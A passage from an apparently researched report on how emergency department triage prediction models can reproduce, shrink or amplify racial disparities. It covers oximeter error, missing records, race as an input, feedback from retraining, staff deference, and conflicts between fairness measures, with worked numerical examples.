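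The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is stricter draft guidance, but it is non-binding. It recommends testing devices on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones and checking how much the error varies between them. But Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would allow a difference of 1.5 points, about the largest they found. The draft was not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year. In Britain, the regulator does not approve devices directly, and compliance with the international standard is expected but not mandatory.

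Sensor errors can also affect a patient's medical history. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which scoring based on oxygen readings detected about 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in White ones. If a doctor misses a sleep apnea diagnosis as a result, later predictors won't have it as an input.

### Missing medical history

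American hospitals keep a "problem list" of each patient's conditions, and many predictive models use it. If diabetes is not on the list, the model's input for diabetes is zero, whether the patient doesn't have the disease or has never been tested. People with little access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* explains that hospitals also often lack records of care elsewhere, and access to care affects how people move between providers.

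Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, tested how much these gaps matter. They used a version of TriageGO, a triage tool developed at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and records of 61,782 visits to the hospital's ED by Black and non-Hispanic White adults in 2016 and 2017. Without using race as an input, the tool estimates each patient's risk of admission, of an emergency procedure within 12 hours of leaving the ED, and of a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care. It then converts the three risks into an urgency level.

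The researchers trained the model on problem lists from triage. They tested it twice on the same visits, first with the list at triage and then with the fuller list at the end of the patient's care. The table shows the false negative rate, which is the share of patients with each outcome whom the model failed to flag.

| Outcome | Black patients, list at triage | Black patients, final list | White patients, list at triage | White patients, final list |
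|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| Emergency procedure | 87.6% | 80.5% | 95.8% | 91.3% |
| Critical outcome | 66.9% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 57.6% |

Fuller lists helped both Black and White patients, and the improvements did not differ significantly between the groups. For admission, the gap between them grew slightly, from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. The model's ability to rank patients by risk of admission improved almost equally for both groups. However, false alarms also rose, by 2.8 percentage points for Black patients and 5.2 for White patients.

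The experiment showed that missing data made predictions worse for everyone, with small and inconsistent differences by race. Some later accounts overstate this result. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a 2026 review, cites the experiment as showing that racial disparities in missing data made predictions worse for the affected groups.

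However, the experiment doesn't prove that missing history is harmless to equality, because the final lists were also incomplete and the method can't fill in conditions that nobody recorded. At triage the list was empty in about 36% of visits by each group. By the end it was empty in 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of White patients'. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) and more likely to go home from the ED, which gave staff less opportunity to add diagnoses.

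It probably also exaggerates how much better a predictor with full histories would be. Staff presumably add more diagnoses for patients they admit, so a long final list partly reflects the outcome the model predicts. The results held when Teeple and colleagues left sepsis and acute kidney injury as they were at triage, but other late entries, such as pneumonia, could also be the reason for admission.

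Developers often fill gaps with estimates, for example by replacing a missing blood pressure with the average. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* found that no such method consistently gave better results for marginalised groups. A method that helped a group in one setting could harm it in another.

### Nurses' scores and notes

Many predictive models also use the nurse's urgency score, which was the most influential input in the Boston children's model. If nurses underrate some groups, the effect on the model's predictions depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart and whether the label it was trained on is sound.

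Suppose 15% of group A's level-3 patients need a bed, but 20% of group B's do, because nurses have wrongly placed some sicker group B patients at that level. Group A makes up four fifths of level-3 patients. A model whose inputs don't distinguish the groups will predict a 16% risk for everyone at level 3, which is four percentage points too low for group B. If the inputs do distinguish them and the model is trained on a perfect label, it will predict 15% for group A and 20% for group B, correcting the nurses' mistake.

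The Boston model did the opposite. Coggan and colleagues calculated how much each input contributed to each prediction, and found that a non-urgent score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an urgent score raised it more for White children. The model learned this pattern from the decisions of doctors, who had admitted a smaller share of Black and Hispanic children than of White children with the same score. The model was right if those children were less ill, but if doctors were admitting too few of them, it added the doctors' bias to the nurses'.

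Leaving out a human judgement may barely reduce accuracy. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a test on 46,912 visits to six EDs in the Mount Sinai health system. Triage nurses predicted admission correctly in 81.6% of visits and a model did so in 85.4%. Combining the two did not improve accuracy. But the model included software for analysing clinical text, so it may already have used what the nurses wrote.

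*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Black patients' records are more likely to contain negative descriptions. Triage notes can also reveal a patient's language, as some did in the Michigan study of waiting times, so removing the language field does not necessarily hide it from a model.

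### Past use of services

Past admissions are a useful sign of serious illness, but they also depend on doctors' decisions about whom to admit. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure and each came to the ED twice last year. Doctors admitted one both times and sent the other home both times. A model that uses past admissions will probably give the patient who was admitted a higher score today. The earlier decisions affect the new score even if the training label is perfect.

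Frequent ED visits can mislead a model in the other direction, especially in deprived areas, where people make more visits for minor problems. If most frequent visitors go home, the model may associate many visits with low risk and underestimate the risk when one of these patients has a heart attack.

Diagnoses also partly reflect a patient's past use of care. In the Johns Hopkins model, a recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure lowered a patient's predicted risk of all three outcomes. This may be because people with the diagnosis are more likely to have a regular doctor, or because other diagnoses on the list already account for the harm high blood pressure does. The diagnosis was on record at triage in 23% of Black patients' visits and 16% of White patients', so this effect would lower scores in a larger share of Black patients' visits.

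### Why deleting race does not make a model blind

A developer can delete race from the inputs, but postcode, language, insurance and diagnosis codes carry much of the same information. Some diagnosis codes, such as the one for sickle cell disease, are very revealing, because in the United States the disease mostly affects Black people. Weaker clues can also reveal a patient's group when combined. Suppose group B makes up 20% of patients and group A the rest, so the odds that a patient belongs to group B are 1 to 4. The patient's postcode is three times as common in group B as in group A, their type of insurance twice as common, and one of their diagnoses four times as common. If these clues are independent within each group, the odds become 24 to 4, or a probability of about 86%.

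The Boston data show how different the groups' records can be. To compare similar children, Coggan and colleagues built a model that predicted from the rest of the record whether a child was Black or White, and paired visits by Black children with visits by White children that had similar predictions. They found a match for only 24,867 of the 50,853 visits by Black children, although there were more than twice as many visits by White children.

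A model can reproduce a racial disparity in admissions without data on patients' race. If Black patients are less likely to be admitted and live mostly in certain postcodes, the model gives those postcodes a lower weight, which also affects White patients who live there. Income affects predictions in the same way, through postcode and insurance.

Deleting race can still make a difference if the remaining inputs are poor proxies.

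### Admission models with and without race

Licoppe and colleagues measured this difference using MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They kept the 376,211 visits with complete records and trained two neural networks to predict admission from complaint, age, sex, vital signs, triage score, and time and mode of arrival. One network also had race as an input. They started both networks from the same weights, fed them the same data in the same order, and repeated the training 50 times to average out chance differences.

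| Group | Admitted | Average change in predicted chance when race was added | Admitted patients flagged, without race | Admitted patients flagged, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 points | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 points | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 point | 58.4% | 55.2% |

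(The paper's abstract gives different changes, which come from a second analysis with equal-sized groups, alongside effect sizes from the first.)

Compared with the model without race, the model with race failed to flag about 735 more of the 7,113 admitted Black patients in the test data, but it raised about 770 fewer false alarms among Black patients who were not admitted. Overall accuracy was 76.75% for both models, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed either difference.

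When Licoppe and colleagues shuffled the race labels at random, the average changes nearly vanished, so the changes came from race. They also show that the first model's inputs did not fully reveal race, since adding it would otherwise have changed very little. But those inputs did not include postcode, insurance, language or medical history, and a model that used them would probably lose less when race was removed.

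The model without race still flagged a smaller share of admitted Black and Hispanic patients than of admitted White patients. Proxies for race may be part of the reason, but a gap like this can arise without them. If a group has fewer high-risk patients, more of its admissions come from people with middling scores, who fall below the cut-off.

### The debate on race as an input

The best argument for including race is that the same input can mean different things in different groups. At an oxygen reading of 93%, a patient with dark skin may have a lower true level than the reading shows. A patient with a level-3 score may be sicker than the score suggests if nurses underrate how sick patients in that group are. A model given race as an input and trained on a sound label could learn to rate those patients as more urgent, in which case leaving race out would harm the people it was meant to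 protect.

Developers can also use race to even out a model's errors across patient groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* takes this approach with data from MIMIC-IV and a Boston children's hospital. The data used to train and check the model must include race, but a nurse may not need to enter it for each new patient.

One argument against including race is that it helps a model trained on doctors' admission decisions copy any bias in them. Race is also a crude category. Licoppe and colleagues reduced 33 recorded descriptions of race to five groups by taking the first word of each. Skin tone varies widely within every group, so race is a poor way to correct oximeter readings. A better sensor or a direct measurement of skin tone would be preferable. Licoppe and colleagues recommend leaving race out unless developers have first evaluated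 its effect, and suggest it may be more suitable for auditing a model.

Overall accuracy was the same either way, so we can't use it to decide the question. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) proposes building many admission models that are almost equally accurate and choosing among them by fairness, but this doesn't help if the fairness score relies on the same biased admissions.

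Deciding whether to include race requires evidence on need that does not come from the admission decision. Researchers could take patients with the same score from a model without race and follow all of them, including those sent home. Suppose that among patients with a score of 30%, doctors admit 33% of the White patients and 27% of the Black patients, but 6% of each group die or need time-critical treatment within a few days. Adding race would lower the Black patients' scores although their need was the same, so the hospital should leave it out. If 6% of White patients and 4% of Black patients had these outcomes, the model without race would be overestimating Black patients' risk. If the outcome rates were 6% and 8%, it would be underestimating that risk, and adding race to a model trained on admissions would make the error worse. The hospital would then need a model trained on a better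 measure of need, perhaps with race included.

Licoppe and colleagues did not do such a follow-up. Until someone does, leaving race out of models that predict admission seems the safer choice for triage. Omitting it barely reduces accuracy, and in the Boston data, models that included race flagged about ten percentage points fewer of the Black and Hispanic patients whom doctors admitted. Hospitals should still record race, because they need it to check a model's errors by group.

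## How a predictor reproduces, shrinks or amplifies a disparity

In a hypothetical ED, nurses assign ESI level 2 to 80% of the group A patients who need it and 70% of the group B patients who need it, a disparity of ten percentage points. The hospital then introduces a predictor, and nothing else changes. The predictor reproduces the disparity if the gap stays at ten points, shrinks it if the gap falls to five, and amplifies it if the gap grows to fifteen.

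This compares the predictor with the practice it replaced. A tool that leaves a five-point gap is still unfair, but less unfair than the nurses' decisions were. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes the same argument about courts, citing a simulation in which judges using risk scores produced smaller racial disparities than judges deciding alone.

The shares themselves matter as well as the gap between them. If the tool raised group A's share from 80% to 90% and group B's from 70% to 80%, the gap would still be ten points, but both groups would be better off. Group B's patients would then miss out twice as often as group A's (20% against 10%), up from 1.5 times as often (30% against 20%), so someone who looked only at this ratio would say the tool had amplified the disparity. The gap can also shrink without helping anyone, for example if group A's share fell to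 72% and group B's stayed at 70%.

### Cut-offs and averages

Staff often need a yes-or-no answer from a predictor, such as whether to move a patient up to level 2. The cut-off that produces this answer can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in treatment. In the table, the two groups have equal need and their scores follow the same bell curve, except that group B's scores are 0.2 standard deviations too low.

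| Group A patients flagged | Group B patients flagged | Group B's chance relative to group A's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

The relative disadvantage is greatest when the flag is rarest, so a bias that looks trivial in average scores can matter a lot in the most urgent categories. Licoppe and colleagues' Boston models show the same effect in real ED data. Adding race lowered Black patients' average score by only about three points, but it lowered the flagged share of admitted Black patients by about ten.

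A cut-off does not amplify a disparity by itself, because nurses also have to separate level 2 patients from level 3. If nurses underrate group B by the same 0.2 standard deviations as the predictor and flag the same share of group A, the predictor reproduces their gap. It amplifies the gap if its scores are more biased than the nurses' judgement, or if the hospital applies a cut-off to them where staff used to make a more graded decision.

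Combining many nurses' decisions can also remove a bias. Imagine that groups A and B are the same size, that the patients in each are split evenly among ten nurses, and that every patient needs level 2. Two of the nurses assign level 3 to every group B patient, but all other assignments are correct. Group A therefore gets level 2 every time, and group B gets it 80% of the time. A model that learns from all ten nurses and can tell the groups apart will estimate the chance of level 2 at 100% for group A and 80% for group B. If it recommends level 2 whenever the chance is above 50%, it will recommend level 2 for every patient.

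If six of the ten nurses underrate group B, however, the model estimates 100% for group A and 40% for group B. It then recommends level 2 for nobody in group B, and the gap grows from 60 points to 100. Because of the cut-off, the model recommends what most nurses would choose, so it removes a bias that few nurses share but applies a bias that most share to every patient in the group. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, it would estimate 70% for everyone, and the gap would disappear.

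Both results are derivations, and real scores depend on far more than group membership. The triage studies mostly report averages for whole departments, so they don't show whether a few nurses or most of them cause the gaps.

### Consistency and better labels

A predictor gives the same score to any two patients with the same recorded inputs, no matter who is on duty or how full the waiting room is. This consistency should help most where staff have the most discretion. At Beth Israel, the gap between Black and White patients was wider for the discretionary priority flag than for emergency calls. In Peitzman and colleagues' ED, a protocol determined where patients with a suspected stroke started, which left no room for a gap.

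These are real ED observations, but they concern fixed rules rather than predictors. A rule that sends every suspected stroke to the same place doesn't forecast what doctors will do, but a model trained on admissions does, and it applies any bias in those admissions just as consistently. Consistency therefore shrinks the part of a gap that comes from variable judgement at triage, but it can't fix a biased label or a bad measurement.

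A label closer to need would remove more of the gap. In the earlier example, where doctors admitted 90% of group A's patients who needed a bed and 75% of group B's, a model with a perfect label would give the groups equal scores. If staff gave that model and their own judgement equal weight, the gap would fall from 15 points to 7.5. Obermeyer and colleagues' work on the cost-based program shows, outside the ED, that changing a label can have effects this large.

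The developers of TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins tool, compared its accuracy across groups, and one of them, Jeremiah Hinson, says in *Triage* (Brooks, 2024) that its predictions were equally accurate for each. Predictions can be equally accurate even when the recorded outcomes are biased, and equal accuracy doesn't show whether the model's gap between groups is smaller than the nurses'. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examines the more relevant question of what happened after hospitals began using such a tool.

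### Retraining on decisions the tool has influenced

Hospitals retrain models because patients and practices change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested an ED admission model, trained on 2016 and 2017 data, on records from the following six years. Its accuracy averaged 83.0% without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every six months. Because the simulation used past records, the predictions could not affect who was admitted. In a working ED, predictions might influence admissions, which would then become labels for the next model.

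A short recursion shows what could follow. Let *g* be the gap in admission rates between equally ill patients from the two groups, starting at 15 points. Left to their own judgement, staff would always produce a gap *h*, also 15 points. They give the tool a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The number *k* is how much of the gap in its training data the tool passes on. It is below 1 if the inputs only partly reveal a patient's group, and can be above 1 if a cut-off magnifies the difference. After each retraining, the new gap is:

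*g*(new) = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *k* × *g*(old)

| *w* | *k* | Gap with first model | Second model | Third model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.1 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 19.8 | 25.2 | 31.2 | Keeps growing until it reaches a limit |

If *w* × *k* is below 1, the gap settles at (1 − *w*) × *h* / (1 − *w* × *k*). It ends up above the original 15 points if *k* is above 1 and below 15 if *k* is below 1. Staff trust affects how far the gap moves, but not in which direction. When *k* is below 1, trusting the tool more narrows the gap because the staff's own bias counts for less.

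The recursion is crude, but a similar condition appears in research on "performative prediction", in which predictions change what they predict. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that repeated retraining converges require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail when developers see outcomes only for the people the system accepted. An ambulance service would have this problem if a model advised crews which patients to leave at home, because those patients would have no ED record to learn from.

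For an ordinary triage tool, *w* is probably small, because a doctor decides on admission hours later, with test results that matter more than the tool's score. With *w* at 0.1 and *k* at 1.4, the gap would settle at 15.7 points, barely above where it started. Feedback seems more likely to come through the inputs, because models such as the one Coggan and colleagues trained rely heavily on the nurse's triage score. If a tool helped set that score, the next model would be trained partly on the earlier model's output.

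#### Simulations from intensive care

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated feedback using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston. They assumed that doctors would give only palliative care to any patient the model wrongly predicted would die, and that the patient would then die. They therefore changed these patients' labels from survival to death and retrained the model.

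The model began with a 20% false positive rate: it wrongly predicted death for a fifth of survivors. When doctors trusted every prediction, this rate kept rising. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk barely changed in a logistic regression model, so a hospital that monitored only that measure could have missed the problem. The rate rose more slowly when the model was retrained on all past data instead of only the newest data, and when doctors sometimes ignored the model.

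ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a later simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After a single update, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury.

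Neither simulation compared ethnic or income groups, and both assumed that doctors act on predictions in a particular way. They show that feedback can damage a model, but they don't show that it has widened a disparity. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* said that nobody had yet observed such loops in health care. The newer evidence is mostly simulations and hypothetical cases, and nobody seems to have measured such a loop in an ED.

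Developers of live tools take this risk seriously. Scottish GPs can already see a score for their patients' risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a difficulty in training the score's replacement, because the newer records partly reflect how GPs responded to the old score.

#### Loops that run the other way

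Feedback can also push scores back down. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two hypothetical cases. In the first, a model estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, and the hospital denies a form of life support to anyone below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model estimates a zero chance for similar patients. In the second, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, doctors prevent it, and the warning looks like a mistake.

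The type of feedback loop depends on the label the model is trained to predict. If the label is admission, a high score may lead to more admissions, which confirm the score. If the label is death or deterioration, a high score brings faster care and fewer bad outcomes, so the next model gives similar patients lower scores. For example, if a tool moved group B's patients up the queue and this saved lives, the retrained model might rate them as low-risk and move them back down.

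Accuracy after launch is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with slow-growing tumours, because a model predicts that they will live longer. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy denies treatment to the patients who would benefit. Those patients die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate.

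They also prove, for a simple setting with one treatment and two kinds of patient, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch hasn't changed anyone's outcome, because its old probabilities would then no longer fit. To find out whether a tool has widened or narrowed a gap, a hospital has to compare outcomes with and without it, ideally by randomly assigning departments or teams to use it, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest.

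Doctors' own decisions also create feedback loops. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates doctors who recognise severe cases of a disease more readily than mild ones. Missed mild cases never enter the records, so doctors come to believe the disease is rarer than it is and miss more of them. Some of a predictor's feedback would replace loops like this one rather than add to them.

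### Deference and override

Staff can ignore a biased tool or adopt its bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Some participants also saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men.

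| Advice from the biased model | Clinicians' odds of calling the police, Black men relative to White men |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (could be chance) |
| "You should call for police help" | 1.54 |
| "Flagged for risk of violence" | 1.12 (could be chance) |

This is amplification in the strict sense, because a disparity appeared where the clinicians had shown none. The results for Muslim men and for the non-clinicians were similar. The wording of the advice seems to have mattered a lot. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so rose 2.8-fold, while a flag from the same model had no clear effect.

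The experiment stated the man's race, which may have made participants more careful and hidden a bias they would show at work. It also tested a choice that triage nurses rarely make. Still, it suggests that a tool that displays a risk is safer than one that recommends a triage level, though presumably less useful when the tool is right.

A biased tool may continue to influence staff after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a made-up task of classifying tissue samples and found that people who had worked with a biased system repeated its errors without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce the effect. If the effect occurs in triage, *h*, the staff's own gap, would also change over time in the recursion.

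The opposite problem is selective override. A tool that treats groups equally will still produce unequal decisions if staff overrule it more often for some patients. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside health care. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a sentencing study in which race predicted departures from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants got longer sentences as a result. But the review also cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal racial effects and reported problems with the quality of the research.

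Staff discretion may also move to another part of the process. A county in Pennsylvania switched from a questionnaire to a predictive tool for allocating housing to homeless people. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the questionnaire had tended to score White clients higher than Black clients, and White clients had got housing more often at the same level of predicted risk. After the switch, Black and White clients whom staff assessed with the tool got housing at similar rates. But staff could also use an alternative assessment, and they used it more for White clients, who were more likely to gain from it. Something similar could happen in an ED if nurses followed a predictor's triage levels but could separately flag patients who worried them.

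Studies of child protection show that staff and algorithms can also reduce each other's racial disparities. *Better Together* (2025) describes a field experiment in which some staff saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to investigate a family. Black children had been nearly twice as likely as other children with the same score to face an investigation. The tool reduced this gap and may have closed it, although the estimates are imprecise. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites a Pennsylvania case in which the algorithm had a larger racial gap than the staff, who reduced it by adjusting for the algorithm's limitations.

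Nurses and a predictor can correct each other only when their errors differ. If both underrate the urgency of group B's patients because of the same misleading oxygen readings, neither will catch the other's mistake.

### One model in many hospitals

Hospitals that write their own protocols and train their own nurses make different mistakes, but they would all make the same ones if they bought the same predictor. Suppose five equally busy EDs have gaps of 6, 3, 0, −3 and −6 points, where a positive number means that group B is worse off. These gaps average zero. A shared model that reproduced the first hospital's gap would give all five a gap of 6 points, whereas one that learned the average would give none of them a gap. Real gaps are unlikely to cancel out exactly, because most studies that find a gap find it in the same direction.

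When EDs share a model's errors, a patient underrated at one is also more likely to be underrated at another. If two EDs independently underrate 10% of patients with some unusual presentation, a patient who tries both has a 1% chance of being underrated twice. If both use the same model and the patient's recorded condition has not changed, the chance is 10%. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this "outcome homogenization", and found mixed results when testing whether shared models cause it. The risk is probably smaller in EDs than in hiring, since a patient who comes back has often got worse, which changes the model's inputs.

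*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what each organisation used before. Its main examples are employers and lenders screening applicants, so the result may not apply to EDs, which do not compete for the best patients. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that several algorithms are better than a single one if the single one is no more accurate than any of them. This argument does not apply to a hospital choosing between a good shared tool and a poor local one.

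Uniform errors, however, are easier to find and fix. Researchers needed data from millions of visits to detect small gaps in nurses' triage scores, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost-based program with data from one hospital. Changing only the label that the program was trained to predict could correct much of that bias, while retraining thousands of nurses would be slow.

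## Fairness measures for triage predictors and methods of correction

A hospital has to choose a measure to check whether a predictor treats groups of patients alike. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives formulas for several measures, three of which are especially relevant to triage. In the formulas below, *S* is the patient's score, *G* is the patient's group, and *Y* is 1 if doctors admit the patient and 0 if they do not. The predictor flags a patient as urgent if *S* is above a cut-off *t*.

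- Calibration within groups: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*. A patient with a score of 30% has a 30% chance of admission, whichever group they belong to.
- Equal false negative rates: P(*S* ≤ *t* | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*S* ≤ *t* | *Y* = 1, *G* = B). A patient whom doctors will later admit is equally likely to go unflagged in either group.
- Equal selection rates: P(*S* > *t* | *G* = A) = P(*S* > *t* | *G* = B). The tool flags the same share of each group, however ill its patients are.

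Equal selection rates are hard to justify in triage, because an older or sicker group should get more flags. But comparing selection rates is the only one of the three measures that does not rely on admissions, which matters if admission decisions are biased.

In triage, missed cases usually do the most harm. A false negative can leave a seriously ill person waiting behind less urgent patients, while a false alarm delays other people a little. Being flagged as urgent helps the patient, unlike a high risk score in a criminal court, which can lead to a longer sentence.

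A hospital can reduce missed cases by lowering the cut-off, but this produces more false alarms. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a cut-off of 20% caught 92.4% of admitted patients but also flagged about 56% of those who were not admitted. Flagging more than half of the waiting room does little to help the nurse decide whom to call next.

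Measuring a gap in false negative rates also takes a lot of data. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) simulates a model that catches 95% of cases in one group and 90% in another. The second group makes up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group are cases. Estimating that five-point gap to within one point takes at least 96,000 labelled records.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a predictor gives every patient a score of either 60% or 10% and flags everyone who scores 60%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

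| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% | 500 patients, 300 admitted | 200 patients, 120 admitted |
| Scored 10% | 500 patients, 50 admitted | 800 patients, 80 admitted |
| Admission rate | 35% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 14% (50 of 350) | 40% (80 of 200) |
| False positive rate | 31% (200 of 650) | 10% (80 of 800) |

The tool misses admitted patients in group B nearly three times as often as in group A, because more of group B's admissions come from patients with low scores. The hospital could equalise the false negative rates by also flagging a random 514 of group B's 800 low-scoring patients. But then doctors would admit only 24% of flagged patients in group B, compared with 60% in group A, and nurses would have good reason to take group B's flags less seriously.

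Chouldechova proved that this conflict is unavoidable with the following equation, in which *p* is a group's admission rate and PPV is the share of flagged patients whom doctors admit:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If PPV is the same in both groups but *p* is not, at least one of the two error rates must differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for average scores, without a cut-off. Let *x* be the average score of admitted patients and *y* the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group the average score equals the admission rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, only one value of *p* solves this equation, so the groups must have the same admission rate. The exception is perfect prediction,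 where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

The proof applies to any method of scoring, including a nurse's estimates, so a hospital can't avoid the conflict by rejecting software.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that its error rates differed between Black and White defendants, and its developer replied that a high score was equally predictive for the two groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

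False negative rates can differ between groups even when a model is unbiased. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) gives the example of a disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jewish infants than among others. A model would likely catch a smaller share of the cases among other infants, and equalizing the shares would conflict with accurate predictions for each group.

### Passing every test on a biased label

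A predictor can pass every test computed on admissions and still miss patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. Suppose doctors admit 90% of group A's patients who need a bed and 75% of group B's, but group B is sicker, so doctors admit 180 from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need a bed | 200 | 240 |
| Admitted | 180 | 180 |
| Sent home despite needing a bed | 20 | 60 |
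| Admitted patients whom the tool flags | 144 | 144 |
| Other patients whom the tool flags | 82 of 820 | 82 of 820 |
| False negative rate, measured by admission | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate, measured by need | 27% | 37.5% |

The tool is perfectly fair when judged by recorded admissions. In each group, it flags 22.6% of patients and misses 20% of those admitted, and 64% of flagged patients are admitted. Judged by need, however, it misses 54 of 200 patients in group A (27%) and 90 of 240 in group B (37.5%). The equal selection rates are also misleading, because more patients in group B should have been flagged.

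The last row assumes that the tool flags 10% of wrongly discharged patients, the same rate as for everyone else who went home. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) proved in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that, under this assumption, the hidden gap equals the difference between the doctors' error rates multiplied by the difference between the tool's flagging rates for admitted and discharged patients. Here that is 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.10), or 10.5 percentage points. A better predictor of admissions would have a larger hidden gap. A perfect one would miss 10% of the patients who needed a bed in group A and 25% in group B. It would miss fewer patients in both groups, but the gap would grow to 15 points.

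The assumption may be too pessimistic, since wrongly discharged patients probably look sicker than most people who go home. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the same problem in criminal justice, where courts have records of arrests but not of all crimes. It calculates the range of possible error rates without assuming anything about what the hidden cases look like. In this example, the actual false negative rate could be from 18% to 28% in group A and from 15% to 40% in group B.

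Admissions alone therefore can't show which group the tool serves worse. But for group B's true rate to be as low as the recorded 20%, the tool would have to flag at least 48 of the 60 patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. That seems unlikely, because the doctors had more information than the tool and still did not think those patients were ill enough to admit.

Testing the model against a second outcome can reveal some of the problem. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) did this for models trained with poor labels to recognise normal X-rays. It compared their scores with other outcomes from hospital records, such as length of stay, and found differences in calibration between groups. An ED could do the same with deaths and time-critical treatments.

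### Four ways to correct a model

Reweighting changes how much each past visit counts in training. In the earlier example with equal need, doctors admitted 180 patients from group A and 150 from group B. A developer could count each group A admission as 0.92 of a visit and each group B admission as 1.1, with small adjustments to the other visits, so that each group has 165 weighted admissions. The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* cites a postpartum depression model in which reweighting reduced the gap in the share of cases caught from 19 percentage points to 2. In the ED example, however, the training data would still record the 50 group B patients whom doctors wrongly sent home as not needing a bed.

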